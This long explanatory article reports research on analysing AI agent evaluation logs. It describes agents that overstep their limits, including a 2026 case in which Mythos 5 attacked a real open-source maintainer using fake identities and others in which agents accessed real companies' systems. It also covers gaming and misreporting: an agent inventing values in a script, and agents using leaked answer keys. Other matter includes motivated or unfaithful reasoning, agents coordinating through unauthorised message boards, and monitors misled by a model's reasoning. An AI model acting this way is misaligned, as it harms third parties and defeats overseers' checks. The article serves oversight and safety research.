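C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of *n*. With exactly five attempts, the result is 1 if all succeeded and 0 otherwise. With eight successes in ten attempts, it is 56/252, or 22%. An agent can therefore have a high average success rate and still score badly on pass^5. This makes pass^5 an appropriate measure for a customer-service agent, which has to be reliable every time.

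The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write a rubric, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it, and then checked every task themselves. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
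- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous or the simulated customer departed from them. One task referred to a "wasted" certificate without saying what that meant.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading program was at fault. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

Removing the flawed tasks, which made up half of the total, raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

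But the researchers dropped the flawed tasks instead of correcting and regrading them. Some of those tasks may have been harder than average, especially since the search started from tasks that agents failed. The 40.0% is a fair score for the 25 sound tasks, but agents might have scored differently on all 50 with correct answer keys.

The models could not have done this analysis alone. Here are their labels, and those of a separate team of people at Amazon, compared with the researchers' own:

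| Who checked the tasks | Flawed tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon team | 20 | 4 |

GPT-5's labels alone would put the share of flawed tasks at 70%. The formula for *p* uses its two error rates to correct this to 50%: (0.70 − 0.48) / (0.92 − 0.48). The correction has to work here because the error rates come from the same 50 tasks, but in a larger study it would let people label only a sample.

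The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the pass^5 scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A passing score can be misleading too. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They then used GPT-5 to check 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, instruction violations and other problems.

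In eight known cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions that agents have to research on the web, an agent came across the official answer in a public copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. Not all of these agents cheated. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on without the answer, and in another, GPT-4.1 decided not to use it. A rubric that flags every run in which the answer appears would therefore overstate cheating.

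Other shortcuts were harder to excuse. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. One agent guessed the results from prior knowledge. Another ran into errors and edited the script to include invented values.

The most serious problem the logs revealed was in the test itself, and the scores alone would not have exposed it. The researchers had run τ-Bench Airline with an agent from the benchmark's official code. The agent puts worked examples into the model's prompt, and the file of examples contained actual test tasks. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on these runs before they found this, and they discarded all the scores.

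The same runs included costly mistakes. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100. The benchmark scores such runs no lower than a polite refusal to help.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared runs in which the agent checked its work with runs in which it didn't:

| Benchmark | Success when the agent checked | Success when it didn't | Ratio |
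|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| CORE-Bench | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |

For SciCode, success means solving at least one part of a task. These ratios are consistent with self-verification being helpful, but they can't establish that it is. An agent may check more often on easy tasks because it has something to check, and stronger models may check more and also succeed more. The fourth principle applies here. Replaying the same run with and without its checks, as Luo and colleagues did up to the first complete solution, comes much closer to measuring their effect.

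The researchers validated three of their rubrics by hand, on 31 to 49 flagged runs each, and agreed with 87–100% of the flags. They didn't measure how many cases the rubrics missed, because that would have meant reading many long, unflagged transcripts. The three rubrics covered instruction-following and checking, not cheating, so the eight confirmed cases can't be used to estimate how often agents come across answers.

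In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes earlier work in which it similarly used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

### Refusals that looked like failures

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models made by two unnamed developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 security puzzles. By the usual measure, the newest models from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once.

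The researchers first read a sample of failed runs, then counted messages. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this text through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score was a poor measure of whether it could solve those puzzles, because it hadn't tried to in almost a third of its attempts.

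Three other models gave up less openly. In the failed runs that the researchers examined, 20–60% of these models' messages said that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The scoring program counted all of this as inability. The researchers didn't rerun the models with better instructions, so the study doesn't establish how many more puzzles they would have solved.

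Message counts and a keyword search were enough to reveal the worst problem. To find less obvious forms of giving up, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read transcripts one message at a time, which was more reliable than giving it a whole transcript. Reading 90 failed runs this way cost about £300. The researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

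### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, developers usually want to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. The task is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

A step in a failed run is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue correctly from there, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. When the refund agent looks up the wrong order and then cancels and refunds it, the lookup is the decisive step, although the harm happens later.

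Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. They also had to imagine what would have happened after a correction, because they didn't rerun the agents.

The researchers tried three methods, mostly with GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading step by step was best at finding the decisive step, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. Reading everything at once was best at naming the agent responsible, which it did correctly 53.5% of the time.

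Results have improved a lot since. The benchmark has 126 short logs of up to ten steps and 58 logs that are mostly longer, with up to 130 steps, and scores differ between them:

| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Always choosing the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Statistical model without a language model | 36.5% | 24.1% |
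| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The second and third rows come from *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026). The last two come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked each model directly to name the step. Its percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so the two models differ there by a single run. Both still clearly beat the 2025 result. On long logs, even choosing the longest step does better than GPT-4o, one of the older judges.

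*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overall score. In its method, a model first maps which earlier results each step used. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and compares the candidates. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

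With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 logs and the right agent in 72.3%. The best 2025 method would find the right step in about 16.5% of logs with the same mix of short and long ones. Part of the improvement comes from better models, since one of the three original methods reached 31.5% with GLM-5.2. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one 71.7% of the time, but this is less useful for logs of ten steps or fewer, where that range can cover most of the run.

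Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they knew which step was responsible (*ReCast*, 2026). DeFA found the step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and simply asking the same model found it in 69.7%. Cleaner labels may partly explain the higher scores, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those an agent makes by itself.

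TRAIL is another benchmark from 2025. Deng and colleagues say it provides a classification of errors, along with logs in which people have annotated what went wrong.

For now, the step a model picks as the cause of a failure is a reasonable place for a developer to start reading, but the choice is not reliable. Totals across runs may be more useful than individual answers. In the 2025 study, all three methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about particular runs. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to work on first.

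### When to trust a model's reading

One objection to having a model read the logs is that it may make the same errors as other judge models, which have missed false successes and given too much weight to confident wording. Adding a second judge to check the first wouldn't solve this, because the second would need checking too.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still read logs competently. They also argue that reading existing logs usually costs less than running more tests.

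Models can answer narrow questions about logs reliably. In the Cybench analysis, a model could identify refusals almost perfectly, because the evidence was usually a message in which the agent refused or gave up. Deciding whether an airline task was flawed was harder, because it required interpreting the policy, the customer's wishes and the answer key together. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 25 sound tasks, even though it had a detailed rubric and had to cite evidence. Finding the decisive step in a run is harder still, because the model has to judge how the run would have gone if that step had been different.

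It often helps to break a broad question into narrow ones. A judge asked "Did the agent handle the refund properly?" may rely on the agent's account, but the accountant can look up the answer to "Which tool call queried the refund's status, and what did it return?" Yang and colleagues got a similar benefit when they had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the records.

Citations help mainly with identifying false alarms. If a model flags a rule violation by the agent and cites message 212, a person can check that message. A report of no violations has no such message to cite, so measuring how many violations the model misses requires testing it on runs with known violations.

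Comparing a judge's labels with people's labels avoids an endless series of judges checking judges, but people disagree too. The researchers and the Amazon team reached different conclusions on nine of the 50 airline tasks. The comparison also goes out of date. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating it whenever the model that reads the logs changes. A change in the agents is also a good reason to repeat it, because a new agent may refuse, cheat or give up in ways that the rubric doesn't describe.

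## Two investigations from logs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and companies outside the tests. Both largely succeeded in using transcripts to work out what the agents had done. Working out why was much harder, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation after six weeks.

### An alarm from ordinary network monitoring

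AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, in which an agent has to find protected data. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

AISI's *Incident Report* dates this conduct to 25–28 July. Staff learned of it on the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

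The alarm went off partly by luck, because the agent had used Tor. The same conduct over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. The transcripts contained much better evidence, but nothing was checking them for such conduct during the runs. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that that summer's incidents were otherwise different but had this failure in common, saying "they weren't being monitored". AISI has since added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

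Once staff knew there was a problem, they went through all 122 runs, combining automated scans of the transcripts with expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, and the rest of the table follows from AISI's figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
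|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count of runs is more reliable than the count of actions. AISI says the 19 actions cluster into a few connected behaviours, mostly one agent's sustained effort, so another team could have divided the same events into a different number of actions. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Someone who read only a later transcript would see an agent using an account it hadn't created, and would need the earlier transcript to learn where the account came from.

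The review also showed that AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. This doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In August, AISI said that it was also auditing its past evaluations for similar conduct that might have gone unnoticed.

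### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic, by contrast, was looking for incidents that had not triggered any alarm. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

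Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents, which the company announced on 30 July.

In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a set that the first search had missed. Those runs had also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the incident once it scanned those transcripts, so the problem with the first search seems to have been its coverage. That search had found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, but the size of a search is little help in spotting relevant transcripts that it left out.

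Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training, subagents and many evaluations unrelated to security. In the first stage, it searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage.

Using two stages saves computing time. If a model took ten seconds per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 152 years, while reading 9.2 million would take about three. The first stage can be crude because an agent can't attack a system on the internet without contacting it, and that usually leaves an address in the transcript. Many harmless transcripts contain addresses too, so the second stage needs a reader that can distinguish them from attacks.

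False alarms in the first stage only add to the second stage's work, but a missed incident is lost for good. If the first stage passes on a share *s*₁ of real incidents and the second recognises a share *s*₂ of those, the whole search finds:

share found = *s*₁ × *s*₂

For example, if the first stage catches 95% of the relevant runs and the second stage catches 90% of those, the search finds 85.5% overall. A better model in the second stage can raise its rate, *s*₂, but it can't recover a run that the first stage discarded. The first stage could miss a run in which the agent wrote a script that contacted an outside machine, if the log recorded no address.

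### Why finding the same four incidents is limited evidence

The large scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Missing any of the four would have shown that the scan was inadequate, but four incidents are a very small test. A scan that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time.

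The four incidents are also probably easier to find than an unknown one. They all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, three had already turned up in a cruder search, and Anthropic knew about all of them before it started the large scan. An incident in an ordinary programming task might look different.

If the 472 million discarded transcripts contained five incidents, a random sample of a million would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Testing the scan on made-up incidents, which Dubois and colleagues suggest using when real cases are too rare, would be more practical.

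### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic said that its first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated.

On 9 September, Anthropic said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It is most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package during its run.

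A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives because the model can omit things that affected its choices, or write a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Anthropic therefore tried methods that rely less on the model's own account.

### Showing single tool results to fresh copies

In one test, the researchers showed each tool result from Mythos 5's run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

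So the model could recognise the evidence when it saw it in isolation. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. But that difference can't explain most of the gap, since the model in the run took a view on nearly three quarters of the results and almost always called them simulated.

There is also a more innocent reason for some gap. The prompt had told the model in the run that it had no internet access, which is a good reason to be sceptical of any single sign that the internet was real. But such signs should add up. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and that each tool result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten results, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about ten to one, that the internet is real. (This assumes that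 the results are independent, which is too generous, because a good simulation would produce many realistic results.)

Mythos 5's stated view changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time shortly after it committed to its plan, but almost never when it published the package much later.

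### Rerunning the model from a logged point

A log that preserves exactly what a model read also makes experiments possible. Researchers can cut a transcript at a chosen action, change a piece of evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model acted because it believed the systems were simulated, signs that they were real should make it take that action less often.

Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan, and with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

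| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
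| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the company's site 69% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

When there were signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real in 88% of those reruns, compared with 11% without the signs, but carried on about as often. This is the best evidence against the July explanation. An unambiguous statement did stop the model from using the original route, so the result doesn't show that it disregarded whether the target was real.

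Opus 4.7 had written all along that its target was real, and said it was authorised to attack it. In the reruns, evidence about authorisation made a large difference to its conduct, which supports the reason it gave but doesn't make it a good one. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

Reruns can also show how much of a good outcome was luck. In the third incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the transcript alone would have made this limit look more reliable than it was. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know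 whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

Rerunning a model from a logged point also has weaknesses. Everything the model has already done stays in its context, and it may continue the pattern. Anthropic measured this by adding a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three more turns had passed. In longer reruns, another model also has to invent the tools' replies, and a model usually grades the outcome. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

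### AISI's replays with altered facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues applied a similar method to the AISI incident. They started from the summary that the harness produces when it compacts a long conversation. The summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so they replaced these with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another model simulated all the tool results, and nothing reached the internet.

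The researchers either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 (the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%). Only this instruction made a large difference, and plain statements that the maintainer was a real person didn't stop the attack. In Anthropic's reruns, by contrast, a plain statement that the host was on the public internet was enough to stop the original attack.

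Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5 noted in 90% of its answers that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some would have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these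 mistakes more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

### Actions, reasons and beliefs

A transcript is strong evidence of what an agent did through its tools, and records kept by outside systems can confirm it. Investigators can still get details wrong. Anthropic first wrote that its research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one. The model had tried to access several, and someone reading quickly can mistake an attempt for a success.

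The evidence about the models' reasons is weaker, but reruns can strengthen it. In reruns, authorisation affected what Opus 4.7 did, while subtle signs that the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5. These results describe what the models tend to do from a given point, so they make some explanations of the original run more likely than others without proving any of them.

No log can show whether Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation. The transcript could be the same whether the model sincerely misread the evidence or wrote whatever let it continue. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this either. Mythos 5 normally admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that no operator would read the answer. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled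 back only 7% of the time.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools' output contained some sign of "this is real". The tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

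Written reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking the logs. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. It would be sensible to judge the actions first without the reasoning, then judge them again with it, and investigate any run where the two verdicts differ.

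### What outside reviewers have reported

AISI's replays are an outside test of Anthropic's revised view of Mythos 5, and AISI reached a similar conclusion from a different incident. However, the two investigations weren't fully separate. The teams shared and discussed their findings, and AISI used a version of Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5 to classify the results. If Claude models overlook the same things in such reasoning, both investigations could have missed them.

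Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, which matters because the first search failed because it left transcripts out. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review.

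METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a comparable incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days through an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. METR has also checked its own evaluations, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

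In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the company's argument but not whether it had read its logs correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

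Anthropic has published the transcript of its own Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the model's actions with its stated reasons. Rerunning the incident from a logged point also requires access to the same model without its usual safeguards.
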